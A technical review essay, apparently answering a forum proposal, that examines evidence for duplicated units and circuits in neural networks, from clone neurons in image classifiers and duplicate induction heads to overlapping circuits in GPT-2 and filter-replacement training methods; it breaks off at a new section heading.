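Doimo and colleagues studied the last hidden layer, whose neurons feed directly into the scores for each class. Their main tasks were telling odd handwritten digits from even ones, and sorting the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 into 10 and 100 classes. The layer had 512 neurons for the digits and CIFAR-10, and 1,024 for CIFAR-100. For each subset size, they chose 500 random subsets of these neurons. They kept one subset at a time, set the other neurons to zero and measured the error on unseen images without retraining.

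Very small subsets did badly, and each extra neuron helped a great deal. Above a certain size the gains slowed, and a subset of w neurons did about as well as a whole network trained with only w neurons in its last layer. To measure the gains, Doimo and colleagues subtracted the error of an ensemble that averaged the outputs of 20 of the widest networks. The remaining error fell roughly as 1/√w, so halving it took four times as many neurons.

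Averaging independent noisy copies would produce this pattern. If the copies' errors are uncorrelated and each has variance v, the average of n copies has error variance v/n, and its typical error is the square root of that. Doimo and colleagues therefore suggest that each large enough group of neurons in the layer, which they call a clone, contains all the layer's information plus some noise of its own.

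The error curve alone is weak evidence. If a class score is the sum of many contributions of similar size, the error in estimating it from a random sample of w contributions also shrinks as 1/√w, even if no two neurons carry the same information. Two other measurements are more convincing.

One measure is how well a subset of neurons can reconstruct the full layer. For each subset, the researchers found the linear formula that best predicts the activity of every neuron in the layer from that subset, and calculated R², the share of the variation that the formula captures. As the subsets grew, R² rose almost in a straight line up to about 6 neurons for the digits, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 60 for CIFAR-100, then levelled off close to 1.

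The other uses the residuals, the differences between predicted and actual activity. If a subset misses a feature such as pointed ears, every neuron that responds to pointed ears will differ from its prediction on the same photographs, so their residuals will be correlated. In large subsets the average correlation was close to zero, so what the subsets missed looked like independent noise.

A subset becomes a clone when it has roughly enough neurons to keep accuracy on the training images near 100%. This took about 50 neurons for the digits, 100 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100, so the first network could contain about ten separate clones and the other two about five each. These thresholds are approximate, and the paper's appendix gives 64 for CIFAR-10 and 128 for CIFAR-100. A different network design needed somewhere between 170 and 350 neurons for CIFAR-10.

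### When the copies appear

Width alone doesn't produce clones. When Doimo and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 network without weight decay, the subsets' error no longer followed the square-root rule, and the residuals stayed correlated throughout training.

For clones to appear, the network also has to fit its training images perfectly. On ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs, even a network with 8,192 neurons in its last layer got about 8% of the training images wrong. It had no clones, and half the layer couldn't fully reconstruct the rest. In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, Doimo (2025) equates the clone size with the smallest width at which a network can fit its training set.

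Another experiment varied the width of the last layer separately from that of the earlier layers. Widening only the last layer of a narrow CIFAR-10 network left the test error about the same. Widening the earlier layers while holding the last at 128 neurons reduced the error, and clones appeared with as few as 16 to 32 neurons. Extra neurons in the last layer therefore help little if they all receive the same narrow set of signals, probably because they also receive the same errors.

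### Did the copies help find the solution?

The timing of clone formation is directly relevant to the forum proposal. In a CIFAR-10 network trained for 200 epochs, correlations between residuals fell gradually from the start until around epoch 160, when the full network reached zero training error. Subsets of 128 and 256 neurons reached zero training error later, between epochs 160 and 180. Test error fell slightly over those 20 epochs and then stopped improving.

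Complete clones therefore appeared only after the full network had fitted the training images, and most of the improvement on unseen images had come earlier. So training can't have found its solution by searching among complete clones, which look more like a result of its success. Partly formed copies did exist earlier, but these measurements don't show whether they helped.

The copies may still improve the solution once training has found it. The late gain was larger on CIFAR-100, where test error fell from 19.4% to 17.65% between epochs 150 and 185, while the full network's training error was already below 0.1%. The subsets' training error fell sharply over the same period. But the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, also fell about tenfold over those epochs, by my calculation from its fixed schedule. Smaller updates let the weights settle, which can reduce test error by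 itself, so we can't credit the whole gain to the copies.

Randomising clones late in training would probably do harm. A CIFAR-10 network with 128 neurons in its last layer was 95.2% accurate, compared with 96.1% for one with 512. A large subset of a layer's neurons performs about as well as a whole network with a layer of that size, so re-randomising three-quarters of the wider layer could lose about 0.9 percentage points of accuracy. The network would improve only if the new neurons learned enough to more than make up for that loss.

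### Averaging many small solutions

Liu and Tegmark (2023), in *A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling*, developed a similar theory from a much simpler task. They trained networks with one hidden layer to compute y = x², with 1,000 networks at each of nine widths from 1 to 50 neurons. With a smooth activation function, the median squared error fell roughly as one over the width.

Two-neuron networks ended up at several distinct losses, depending on the seed. In the best ones, the two neurons had opposite incoming weights but the same bias (a constant added to the input sum) and outgoing weight. Such a pair gives the same output for x and −x, so the odd powers of x cancel. Training can then fit the x² term, which leaves an x⁴ term as the main error. Liu and Tegmark call these pairs lottery tickets and propose that a wide network contains many of them and averages their outputs.

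This differs from the lottery in Frankle and Carbin's conjecture, where one lucky subnetwork may be enough. Here every ticket contributes. Suppose ticket i has squared error Eᵢ and the errors are uncorrelated. The best weighted average gives more weight to better tickets, and its squared error is

1 / (1/E₁ + 1/E₂ + … + 1/Eₙ).

If all the tickets are equally good, this is E/n. If their number grows in proportion to width, the loss falls as 1/width.

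Liu and Tegmark tested whether width does more than this by comparing each network with this formula's prediction for combining two networks of half the width. A two-neuron network was far better than two one-neuron networks combined, and a four-neuron network was slightly better than two two-neuron ones, but at 20 and 40 neurons there was almost no difference. So extra neurons first make better solutions possible, and later gains look like averaging. Doimo and colleagues found the same pattern in image classifiers, where small subsets improved faster than the square-root rule predicts.

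However, the theory has a serious problem, and the paper opens with a note calling it "questionable". The appendix reports that mirror-image pairs of neurons in wide networks made very similar errors. Networks with 10, 30 and 50 neurons had 5, 15 and 25 pairs respectively, but only about one, two and three independent ones. Going from 10 to 50 neurons would therefore mean averaging three independent tickets instead of one, which would cut the loss to a third, but the observed rule implies a fall to a fifth.

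Both researchers also co-wrote a follow-up, *A Resource Model For Neural Scaling Laws* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The team trained 1,000-neuron networks on the same function, with a penalty that left some neurons unused. The loss again fell as one over the number of neurons in use, but the team looked for averaging of independent errors and didn't find it. The one-over-width rule for this task is therefore well supported, but averaging is probably not the reason for it.

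### One over width or one over its square root

Even if averaging occurred in both cases, the two rules wouldn't necessarily conflict. Squared loss directly includes the output's variance, so averaging n independent copies reduces that part of the loss as 1/n. Classification error counts wrong answers, and how it changes with variance depends on the images near the boundary between classes.

Take a task with two classes. Let m be the margin by which the average of many trained networks favours the right answer on an image, so that m is negative when the average is wrong. A single network adds noise of typical size s, which shrinks as 1/√n. The noise turns some right answers into wrong ones and some wrong answers into right ones. If ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the densities of images just above and just below m = 0, and the noise follows a bell curve, the net increase in error is about

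0.4 (ρ₊ − ρ₋) s.

If the classes meet at a sharp border that the average gets right, many images may lie just above zero and almost none just below. The extra error is then proportional to s and falls as 1/√n. If the classes shade into each other, the densities of images just above and just below zero can be equal. The term in s then vanishes, leaving one proportional to s², so the extra error falls as 1/n, as squared loss does.

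The difference between the two measures may or may not therefore explain the two exponents. Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, argue for the smooth case. They also studied odd and even digits and found that excess classification error fell as the inverse square root of the number of parameters. This is roughly one over the width, since the number of parameters grows roughly as the square of the width. Doimo and colleagues used nearly the same set-up and the same kind of error, but found that it fell as one over the square root of the width. They suggest that weight decay, which the earlier networks lacked, might explain the difference.

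The estimated exponent is also sensitive to the expected error at infinite width. Doimo and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks had test errors of 4.8%, 4.1% and 3.9% with 128, 256 and 512 neurons in the last layer. If the limit is 3.0%, the excess error halves from 1.8 to 0.9 points between 128 and 512 neurons, which fits the square-root rule. If the limit is 3.6%, it falls from 1.2 to 0.3 points, which fits one over width. Doimo and colleagues measured the limit with an ensemble instead of choosing it to fit, but a small mistake in that measurement would still change the exponent.

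Geiger and colleagues' comparison of single networks with ensembles is better evidence about what width contributes. Once networks were wide enough to fit the training data, the average of 20 of them had nearly the same test error at every width, so averaging separate networks provided almost all the benefit of making one network wider. For a fixed amount of computation, Geiger and colleagues recommend averaging several medium-sized networks. A later study, *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019), also found that ensemble error barely changed with width, in networks whose neurons changed substantially during training. In these experiments, widening networks beyond what was needed to fit the training data mostly made their predictions less noisy.

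### Units that a network could do without

Before the work on clones, Casper, Boix and colleagues asked in *Frivolous Units* (2019) why the losing tickets in a wide network do no harm. They distinguished prunable units, whose removal hardly changes the network's outputs, from redundant units, whose activity is a weighted sum of other units' activity.

A neuron can be redundant without being prunable. Suppose two neurons have the same activity u, and their outgoing weights are 5 and −4. Together they contribute u, so a single neuron with a weight of 1 could replace them. But removing only the second leaves a contribution of 5u. A search that relied on removal alone would miss these exact duplicates.

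Casper and colleagues trained several image-network designs at widths from a quarter to four times the usual size. In nearly every comparison, doubling the width more than doubled the number of prunable units, the number of redundant units, or both. The number of other units also grew, but more slowly, so not all of the extra width was surplus.

Frivolous units also multiplied in networks trained on randomly labelled images, which have no general rule to learn, so redundancy is not a sign that a network has found a solution that generalises. Weight decay had only a modest effect on their number, although clones depended on it. These findings are compatible because the tests differ. Casper and colleagues counted a unit as redundant if the rest of its layer could roughly reproduce it. A clone must also fit the training images by itself and leave only independent noise unexplained.

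### Redundant for some classes only

Whether neurons are redundant also depends on the task. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) took networks pre-trained on ImageNet, kept random neurons from the last hidden layer, and trained a new linear classifier on them for a different task. With 20% of that layer's neurons in ResNet50, a standard network, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was within 5% of the full layer's. The table shows the share of neurons they could discard and still keep 90% of the full layer's accuracy.

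| Network | Neurons in the layer | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Pets (37 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Flowers (102 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 70% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 80% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 90% | 90% | 50% | 20% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 95% | 80% | 80% |

The same ResNet50 layer could lose 90% of its neurons for one task but only 20% for another. A layer trained to separate 1,000 kinds of object has more information than a ten-class task needs, so many of the discarded neurons may have been irrelevant to the task rather than copies. This helps explain how ImageNet networks can show diffused redundancy even though Doimo and colleagues found no clones in them. The new classifier can also adapt to the remaining neurons, whereas Doimo and colleagues didn't retrain anything.

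Nanda, Speicher and colleagues found that diffused redundancy decreased as they made the layer narrower. When the layer had only eight neurons, the network needed almost all of them. They also tried dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and a penalty on correlated activity. Both are meant to stop neurons from depending on each other, but they barely affected the redundancy. Training methods that generally encourage neurons to differ may therefore leave the layer about as redundant as before.

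A few classes accounted for most of the lost accuracy. As the researchers removed neurons, accuracy became less even across classes, as measured by the Gini index, which is zero when every class has the same accuracy. With ten equally common classes, a five-point drop in overall accuracy could mean that one class has fallen from 90% to 40% while the others are unaffected. Anyone looking for spare neurons to randomise should therefore check each class separately, or they may erase a feature that only a few classes need.

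### Language-model layers that average

Averaging could also happen across layers. In a language model, each layer adds an update to the hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model predicts the next word. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) argue that most layers make similar noisy corrections whose errors partly cancel, rather than building increasingly abstract features or following a smooth path in small steps.

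They fitted a formula with separate terms for width, depth and amount of data to about 200 results from the Chinchilla family of language models. The part of the loss due to limited depth scaled as depth to the power −1.2 ± 0.3, so it was roughly inversely proportional to depth. In the Pythia models, the middle layers each changed the hidden state by a similar small amount, and these changes shrank as models got deeper. Updates from neighbouring layers pointed in largely unrelated directions, which doesn't fit the idea that the hidden state follows a smooth path through the layers.

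Liu and colleagues trained students of 6 to 48 layers to imitate 128-layer teachers. When all the teacher's layers were the same, so that its hidden state followed a smooth path, the student's loss eventually fell in proportion to 1/depth³. When the teacher's layers were drawn independently at random, the loss fell in proportion to 1/depth, as in the language models.

The evidence is suggestive but incomplete. Students of the smooth teacher also showed a fall of about one over depth before they finished training, so the argument assumes that the language models were close to fully trained. Unrelated updates could also come from layers that do different jobs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't show what individual layers do, and suggest that layers may form groups and average within each group.

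A smaller model makes the averaging explicit. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, trained attention layers to find the two examples most similar to a query and average their labels. Each layer read the same unchanged examples, so the network's output was exactly the average of its layers' predictions. With L layers, the loss is

C + (A − C)/L,

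where A is the average squared error of a single layer and C is the average product of two different layers' errors. This is the variance formula again, with C as the shared part. As depth increased, A and C settled to constants and the loss fell towards C. The shared error arose because every layer had trouble giving exactly half its attention to each of the two right examples and none to the rest.

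More layers with the same weakness can't remove that shared error, but layers that fail in different ways could, provided their individual errors aren't much larger. Induced diversity would help most here. Neither depth nor diversity could help when one layer was enough to solve the task, as when the model only had to copy the label of the closest example.

Peng and colleagues also built versions closer to ordinary Transformers and saw similar signs of one-over-depth improvement, but they don't claim the mechanism operates in full language models. They suggest that giving every averaging layer its own weights may be wasteful and that a model could reuse one layer several times. In their simplest model, reuse would remove the benefit, because a reused layer reading the same examples would repeat the same error. Reuse could help only if something changed between passes, such as the hidden state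 the layer reads.

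## Language models: several circuits for one behaviour

In image classifiers, researchers had to infer duplication from statistics. Language models allow a more direct test, because each component adds its output to a shared running total. Researchers can remove one component's contribution and see what the rest of the model does.

### Attention heads, ablation and patching

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a hidden state for each one. Each layer contains several attention heads and usually a block of ordinary neurons. An attention head scores how well the current token matches each earlier one, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and copies a mixture of information from the earlier tokens in those proportions. A head "attends" to the tokens it gives high weights. If we ignore some rescaling steps, the final hidden state is

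x₀ + (the sum of all head outputs) + (the sum of all neuron-block outputs),

where x₀ represents the token itself. Later components read what earlier ones have added, so removing one component also changes the input to those after it.

Instead of ablating a component, researchers can patch it, which means replacing its signal with the one it produces on another text. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe the usual procedure, which uses a normal text and an altered one that lacks the clue the model needs. Researchers test whether a component is necessary by putting its signal from the altered text into the normal run, and whether it is sufficient by doing the reverse. Automated methods apply the same idea to thousands of connections. One of them, ACDC, works backwards from the model's output and drops every connection whose replacement changes that output by less than a set threshold.

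### Backup heads and self-repair

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues used these methods to trace how GPT-2 small names the indirect object, as in the sentence about Mary, John and the drink. They also discovered the model's backup heads. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues described a more general form of self-repair, which they called the hydra effect. When an important head or layer is removed, other components partly compensate.

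A later study of Llama-2 7B, a much larger model, found that several pathways wrote the answer at the same time when the model reasoned step by step (Dutta and colleagues, 2024, cited by Bayat Makou and colleagues). One pathway took the answer from the question, and others took it from the worked examples or from the reasoning the model had already written. These pathways can substitute for each other only if the answer appears in more than one of those places.

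All of this work examined trained models, so it shows that redundancy exists but not that it helped training. It isn't obvious why training produces backups, since little error is left to correct once the main heads give the right answer. To find out whether duplicates help, researchers have to remove them before learning starts.

### Eight heads that learn the same trick

Given the sequence A B C A B, an induction head helps a model predict C by finding the earlier B and copying what came after it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that the induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which adds information about each token to the position after it. The position of C then contains information about B, which the induction head can search for.

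*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) studies how these heads form in a small model with two layers of eight attention heads each and no neuron blocks. Each training sequence showed two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then repeated one of the characters. The model had to give that character's label. There were 50 characters and five labels, and the labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the model couldn't memorise which label belonged to which character.

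At first the model learned only to choose between the two labels it had just seen, which gave 50% accuracy. After a long plateau, accuracy rose suddenly to 99.99%. The model also handled new characters and new pairs of labels, so it had learned a general rule.

All eight heads in the second layer came to behave like induction heads to some degree. The strongest, Head 3, was 98% accurate when it was the only second-layer head left on. But switching off only Head 3 lowered accuracy by just one or two percentage points, and switching off any other single head made almost no difference. Several of the weaker heads were well over 50% accurate on their own, and adding heads back one at a time steadily lowered the loss.

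These are active duplicates whose contributions add up, unlike GPT-2's backups. They arose without dropout, an obvious possible cause of such redundancy. The first layer also had three duplicate previous-token heads, some of which supplied several induction heads.

### Switching off the duplicates during training

Singh and colleagues then trained the model eight more times from the same starting weights, each time leaving a different second-layer head on and switching off the other seven from the beginning. All eight models reached the same near-perfect performance on the training sequences, but learned somewhat more slowly than the full model.

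This is the most direct evidence so far on whether duplicates help learning. In this task, duplicates sped up learning but weren't necessary for it. Head 3 learned fastest on its own and was the first to form in the full model, as expected if heads compete to reduce the error. Across five sets of starting weights, heads that learned faster alone tended to end up stronger in the full model.

The heads also seem to help each other learn, which a race between them doesn't explain. If the heads were separate attempts, the full model should learn about as fast as its fastest head does alone, yet Head 3 was slower alone than the full model was. Head 1 was the second head to form in the full model and the second strongest, but the third slowest when trained alone. When Singh and colleagues left on only Head 3 and one other head, the model learned almost as fast as with all eight, so one extra head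 provides most of the benefit.

A rough calculation shows how extra heads could speed up learning even if they were all identical. Singh and colleagues found that an induction circuit has three parts that must develop together: passing information from one token to the next, matching, and copying. Suppose the strength of each part grows in proportion to training time t, which is plausible with Adam, the optimiser they used. One head's contribution is the product of the three strengths, so it grows as t³, and n heads together contribute nt³. The time needed to reach a given output is then proportional to 1/∛n, so two heads need 79% of the time that one needs, and eight need 50%. The real benefit levelled off sooner, so the calculation is only a guide to the direction of the effect.

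The experiment varied the number of heads but did not separately vary how different they were. A better test would compare eight heads that start as exact copies with eight that start differently. This would take little compute, since a normal training run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop. The task was also too easy to show whether duplicates prevent failure, because every model with only one head succeeded.

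### Did the extra heads try anything different?

Singh and colleagues tested whether later heads specialise in the cases that earlier ones get wrong, and found mixed evidence. On its own, Head 3 failed on 1,553 of the 78,400 training sequences. A head that had specialised in those sequences should have done better on them than on the full set. Head 5 did worse, with 56% accuracy on them compared with 65% overall, which suggests that they were simply harder. But the heads did divide some of the copying within their shared strategy. When the researchers gave every head perfect attention and tested only its copying, Head 3 made more mistakes on two of the five labels, and Heads 1 and 5 made almost none on those two.

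The model learned another solution to the task when Singh and colleagues forced one head to attend only to the wrong label throughout training. It copied both labels and subtracted the wrong one. This "anti-induction" method sometimes appeared without the intervention when there were only two possible labels, but not when there were more. With five labels, training produced eight heads that used versions of the same strategy and left the alternative unexplored, which is the situation the forum commenter suspected.

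Even so, randomising heads during the plateau could be a mistake. Singh and colleagues held parts of the circuit at their correct values throughout training and watched the rest develop. When matching was already correct, the model learned copying without a plateau. The plateau therefore arises largely because each part is of little use until the others are ready. A head that seems to do nothing may be partly formed, and randomising it would erase that progress.

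### Thousands of valid circuits in a tiny network

Other researchers have looked for redundancy by counting how many circuits can explain one behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran every subnetwork by itself and found 85 circuits that made no mistakes. On average, they found 536 consistent ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates.

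The median number of explanations, meaning combinations of a circuit and a reading of it, rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. These are lower bounds, because the search skipped the densest circuits. Training a network to compute several logic functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. Larger models usually have more units and learn more tasks, so these two effects may work against each other.

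Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't enumerate the circuits in the whole network, so they examined its last layers, with three inputs, two layers of three neurons each and one output. They found 3,209 valid circuits in those layers.

The count of 3,209 circuits comes mainly from combinations of connections, so it doesn't mean the network has 3,209 separate ways to solve the task. If a network has one essential circuit and ten other connections that make no difference, including or leaving out each of the ten gives 1,024 valid circuits but only one working mechanism. These layers have 21 connections, and only three of them lead to the output. Every working circuit must include at least one of those three, so there can be at most three circuits with no connections in common.

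### Two circuits with different connections

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a similar variety in GPT-2 small. Their method learns which connections to keep by minimising

L_fidelity + λ₁ L_sparsity + λ₂ L_completeness + λ₃ L_overlap.

The terms penalise wrong answers, large circuits, circuits whose removal doesn't impair performance on the task, and connections that an earlier circuit already uses. The λs weight the last three terms.

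For the indirect-object task, the method found one circuit with 1,158 connections and another with 1,289, out of about 32,500. On sentences that the full model gets right, each circuit chose the right name every time with all other connections set to zero. The two circuits shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of those used by either. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, but two random sets of these sizes would share about 46, so the overlap was about twice what chance would give. The circuits also shared 64% of their components, so they mostly connect the same heads and neuron blocks in different ways.

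Chen and colleagues argue that both circuits are active in normal use, unlike backups that respond only to damage. But the two circuits aren't redundant in the sense used here, because removing either one lowered accuracy to about 46%, close to chance for a choice between two names. The search was also biased against finding true duplicates, since the completeness term penalises any circuit the model can do without.

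The circuits are more alike than their low overlap suggests. Twenty circuits that the method found for this task all shared only 11 connections, but those 11 alone gave more than 90% accuracy. Three of the 11 gave 87% on their own. These three form a path from the input through the first neuron block and one late attention head to the output.

Removing any one of these three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two lowered it to about 31%. Chen and colleagues conclude that no single connection is indispensable. This pattern would be odd if the model relied on the three as a simple chain, because breaking one link should then do as much damage as breaking two.

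A search barred from using all three connections found no circuit above 80% accuracy for the whole task, but it did find good circuits when run separately for each order in which the two names can appear. Some apparent alternatives may therefore handle only part of the task.

### What the theorem assumes

Chen and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why circuits that overlap little should be common. It assumes that components add to the hidden state without rescaling, and that each connection has a separate, roughly linear effect on the output. It also assumes that the full model's highest-scoring answer leads every other by at least γ, and that removing everything outside a circuit changes each answer's score by at most δ, where δ is less than γ/2. The highest-scoring answer then stays the same, because its lead can shrink by at most 2δ.

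The remaining assumption is that two sets of connections exist that overlap little and contribute almost equally to the output. That is most of what the theorem is supposed to explain. The proof tries to justify it by counting: if there are more possible circuits than distinguishable patterns of output, some circuits must produce nearly the same pattern. With s connections per circuit, the number of patterns is at most

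K = (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D,

where B limits each connection's effect, D is the number of example sentences times the number of scores per sentence, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The number of circuits has to exceed K by a wide margin to guarantee that two of them overlap little.

This condition is very hard to meet. The proof counts one connection for each head and neuron block, which gives 156 for GPT-2 small and fewer than 2¹⁵⁶ circuits of any given size. K is at least 2^D, so recording the scores of just two names on 78 sentences brings K to at least 2¹⁵⁶, and the guarantee no longer holds. The counting argument also shows only that two circuits agree with each other, and they could both be wrong. The theorem gives conditions under which a model would have several valid circuits, but the experiments are better evidence that GPT-2 has them.

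### Duplicates in the model or ambiguity in the search

Search methods can produce different circuits even when the model has only one mechanism. Chen and colleagues reran ACDC with the same threshold but changed the order in which it checked the heads within each layer, and got different circuits. When they ran their own method twice without the overlap penalty, the two circuits for the indirect-object task shared only 18.5% of their connections.

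In their copying task, Bayat Makou and colleagues drew three fresh samples of words for each level of word frequency. Searches at the same level found different circuits that did the same computation. In all but the smallest of their five models, the connections common to most frequency levels recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As with the 11 shared connections in GPT-2, the circuits have a common core and differ mostly in the connections around it.

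Some of the ambiguity may still come from real redundancy on a small scale. Suppose two connections carry the same signal and either is enough. ACDC removes the first one it tests, because the model works without it, and keeps the second, which is now essential. Testing them in the opposite order would keep the other connection instead. Ten such pairs would produce 1,024 different circuits, even though the model has only two interchangeable connections at each of ten places.

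Duplicates of a whole circuit should be both sufficient and unnecessary. The table applies this test to the cases above.

| Model and task | Part tested | Accuracy with only this part | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer model, matching characters to labels | Head 3 (first layer left on) | 98% | 98–99% |
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | Circuit of 1,158 connections | 100% | 46% |
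| GPT-2 small, indirect object | Circuit of 1,289 connections | 100% | 46% |
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | Three shared connections | 87% | 31% |

Only the induction head passes, and it shares its first layer with the other heads. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying task, removing the circuits they used to set ACDC's threshold reduced accuracy to 0%, so those models had no complete backup circuit either. A model can therefore contain many valid circuits but no complete duplicates.

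### Joint removal in a model of cells

The ratios of 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triples from Geneformer, the model of gene activity, need similar care. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* measures redundancy by

R = |d_ABC| / (|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|),

where d is the effect of removing one or more internal features on a feature in a later layer. With the first two features of a triple gone, removing the third usually added very little.

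If three features formed a chain and removing any one blocked it completely, R would be 1/3 for the triple and 1/2 for any pair. If removing one only partly blocked the chain, R would fall between those values and 1. The features in each triple came from layers 0, 5 and 11, so earlier ones could have fed later ones. One triple combined features for two different processes, DNA repair and cell division. Its ratio was 0.56, about the same as for triples from a single process, so a low ratio doesn't require features that do the same job.

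### Does scale add copies or alternatives?

*Neural Thickets* looks for variety around a model instead of inside it. Gan and Isola, who carried out the study, added small random changes to all the weights of a pretrained model and tested each altered version on several tasks. They define solution density as

P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m],

the probability that a random change ε to the weights θ raises the score s by at least m. In the Qwen2.5 family, density rose steadily with size, from 0.5 billion parameters to 32 billion.

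This makes random search practical. Testing 5,000 altered versions should find about five good ones if one in a thousand is good enough, but has only about a 0.5% chance of finding any if the rate is one in a million. For models of up to 8 billion parameters, a vote among the 50 best versions mostly matched or beat standard methods of further training that used the same amount of computation, although voting takes 50 times as much computation per answer. Part of the gain came from better formatting of answers. The later conference version of *Neural Thickets* adds that good versions are also rare around large models that haven't had enough training.

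The altered versions tended to be specialists. Gan and Isola ranked 500 of them on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, and calculated

1 − (the average correlation between the rankings for two tasks).

The result is 0 if the same versions are best at every task and about 1 if success at one task is unrelated to success at another. It rose with model size. Random measurement error would also push it towards 1, so the result isn't conclusive by itself, but voting worked on new questions, which suggests that many of the selected versions really were better.

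Scale therefore seems to add alternative weight settings near a pretrained model. But the network can have only one of these settings at a time, so they don't show that a large model contains several strategies at once, or that it tried them during pretraining. They also specialise in different tasks. Even two that are good at arithmetic may use the same method, and a small change to the weights may only strengthen a circuit that was already there.

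None of these studies counted complete, separately removable circuits across models of increasing size, which would directly test whether larger models have more copies. The induction-head experiment suggests that extra heads can easily become copies. However, the GPT-2 results show how easily a search can misidentify different connections as separate circuits.

Gan and Isola's smallest experiment suggests that variety may depend on the training data as well as on size. They trained a small network to continue curves, then made 1,000 random changes to its weights. After training on many kinds of curve, including waves, straight lines and steps, the altered networks continued the same line in many ways. After training on straight lines alone, nearly all of them gave the same correct continuation. Without training, small changes hardly affected the output.

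## Replacing duplicated units during training

The closest tests of the forum proposal work on single units. Researchers train a network for a while, select some units by a score, give them new random weights and continue training. Several such methods improve the final network. Most of the methods, however, replace units that do nothing rather than units that duplicate each other.

### Dropping overlapping filters

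In *RePr*, Prakash, Storer and colleagues (2018) replaced overlapping units in image classifiers. The units of a convolutional layer are filters, sets of weights that the network applies at every position in the image. The researchers started with a network that was clearly too small, with two layers of 32 filters. It reached 58.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.5% for a large standard network. Even in this small network, many filters were strongly correlated, and removing a single second-layer filter usually lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Surplus width therefore isn't the only cause of duplication.

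Their method trains the full network for 20 epochs, removes the 30% of filters that overlap most with others, and trains the rest alone for 10 epochs. The missing filters then return with new weights. Three rounds of this are enough for most of the benefit. The overlap score of a filter f is

O(f) = (1/J) Σ |f̂ · ĝ|, summed over the other filters g in its layer,

where J is the number of filters in the layer and f̂ is the list of the filter's weights, scaled to length 1. The product f̂ · ĝ is 1 if two filters have the same weights apart from scale, −1 if they are exact opposites and 0 if they are orthogonal (at right angles). Because of the absolute value, opposites count as overlapping too. Each returning filter gets weights that are orthogonal both to its own old weights and to those of the surviving filters, so it can't start out as a copy of either.

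The score measures a filter's total overlap with the rest of its layer, so it can rank a filter with no duplicate above one that has a duplicate. In a layer of 32 filters, a filter with one exact copy and no other overlap scores 1/32, or 0.03. A filter with no copy but a product of 0.1 with each of the other 31 scores 0.10, so the method would remove it first. Exact copies also have equal scores, so the method will usually remove both or neither. If it removes both, the network loses the feature and the remaining filters have to relearn it.

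### How much the choice of filters matters

Prakash and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the filters, using a network with three layers of 32 filters each. All runs lasted 100 epochs.

| Filters removed and replaced | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 72.1% |
| Random ones | 73.4% |
| Least active | 74.1% |
| Most often at zero | 74.3% |
| Smallest weights | 74.6% |
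| Least harmful to remove one at a time | 76.0% |
| Most overlap | 76.4% |

Replacing random filters, the most important control for the forum proposal, gained 1.3 percentage points. Replacing overlapping filters gained 4.3, so about 70% of that gain came from choosing overlapping filters rather than random ones. Replacing inactive filters gained roughly half as much as replacing overlapping ones. Prakash and colleagues did not report the spread across seeds for these figures. With 10,000 test images, sampling error alone is about 0.4 points, so the order of the middle rows means little, but the three-point gap between random and overlapping filters is probably real.

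The reason the method works is less clear. The new filters could be learning features that the network lacked, or the surviving filters could be improving because they trained for a while without the others. Some evidence supports the second explanation. After further rounds, the network with 30% of its filters missing was about as accurate as the full network had been shortly after the first filters returned. Prakash and colleagues also found that the reduced network has to train for some time before the filters return.

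Networks with less overlap between their filters aren't always more accurate. Distillation, in which a small network learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, raised accuracy to 74.8% by itself and to 83.1%, the highest in the study, when combined with filter replacement. Yet the distilled networks had considerably more overlap than the others.

Three rounds cut ImageNet error from 31.3% to 25.5% for VGG-16, but only from 23.7% to 22.4% for ResNet-50 and from 21.5% to 20.7% for ResNet-152. All three networks have far more parameters than ImageNet has training images, so the method can help overparameterised networks. The ResNets may have gained less because their skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, already reduce overlap. In a 100-layer DenseNet, which has even more skip connections, error on CIFAR-10 rose slightly, from 5.3% to 5.6%. The comparison with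 random filters covered only the three-layer network, so we don't know how much of the gain in the larger networks depended on finding overlap.

### Resetting idle units

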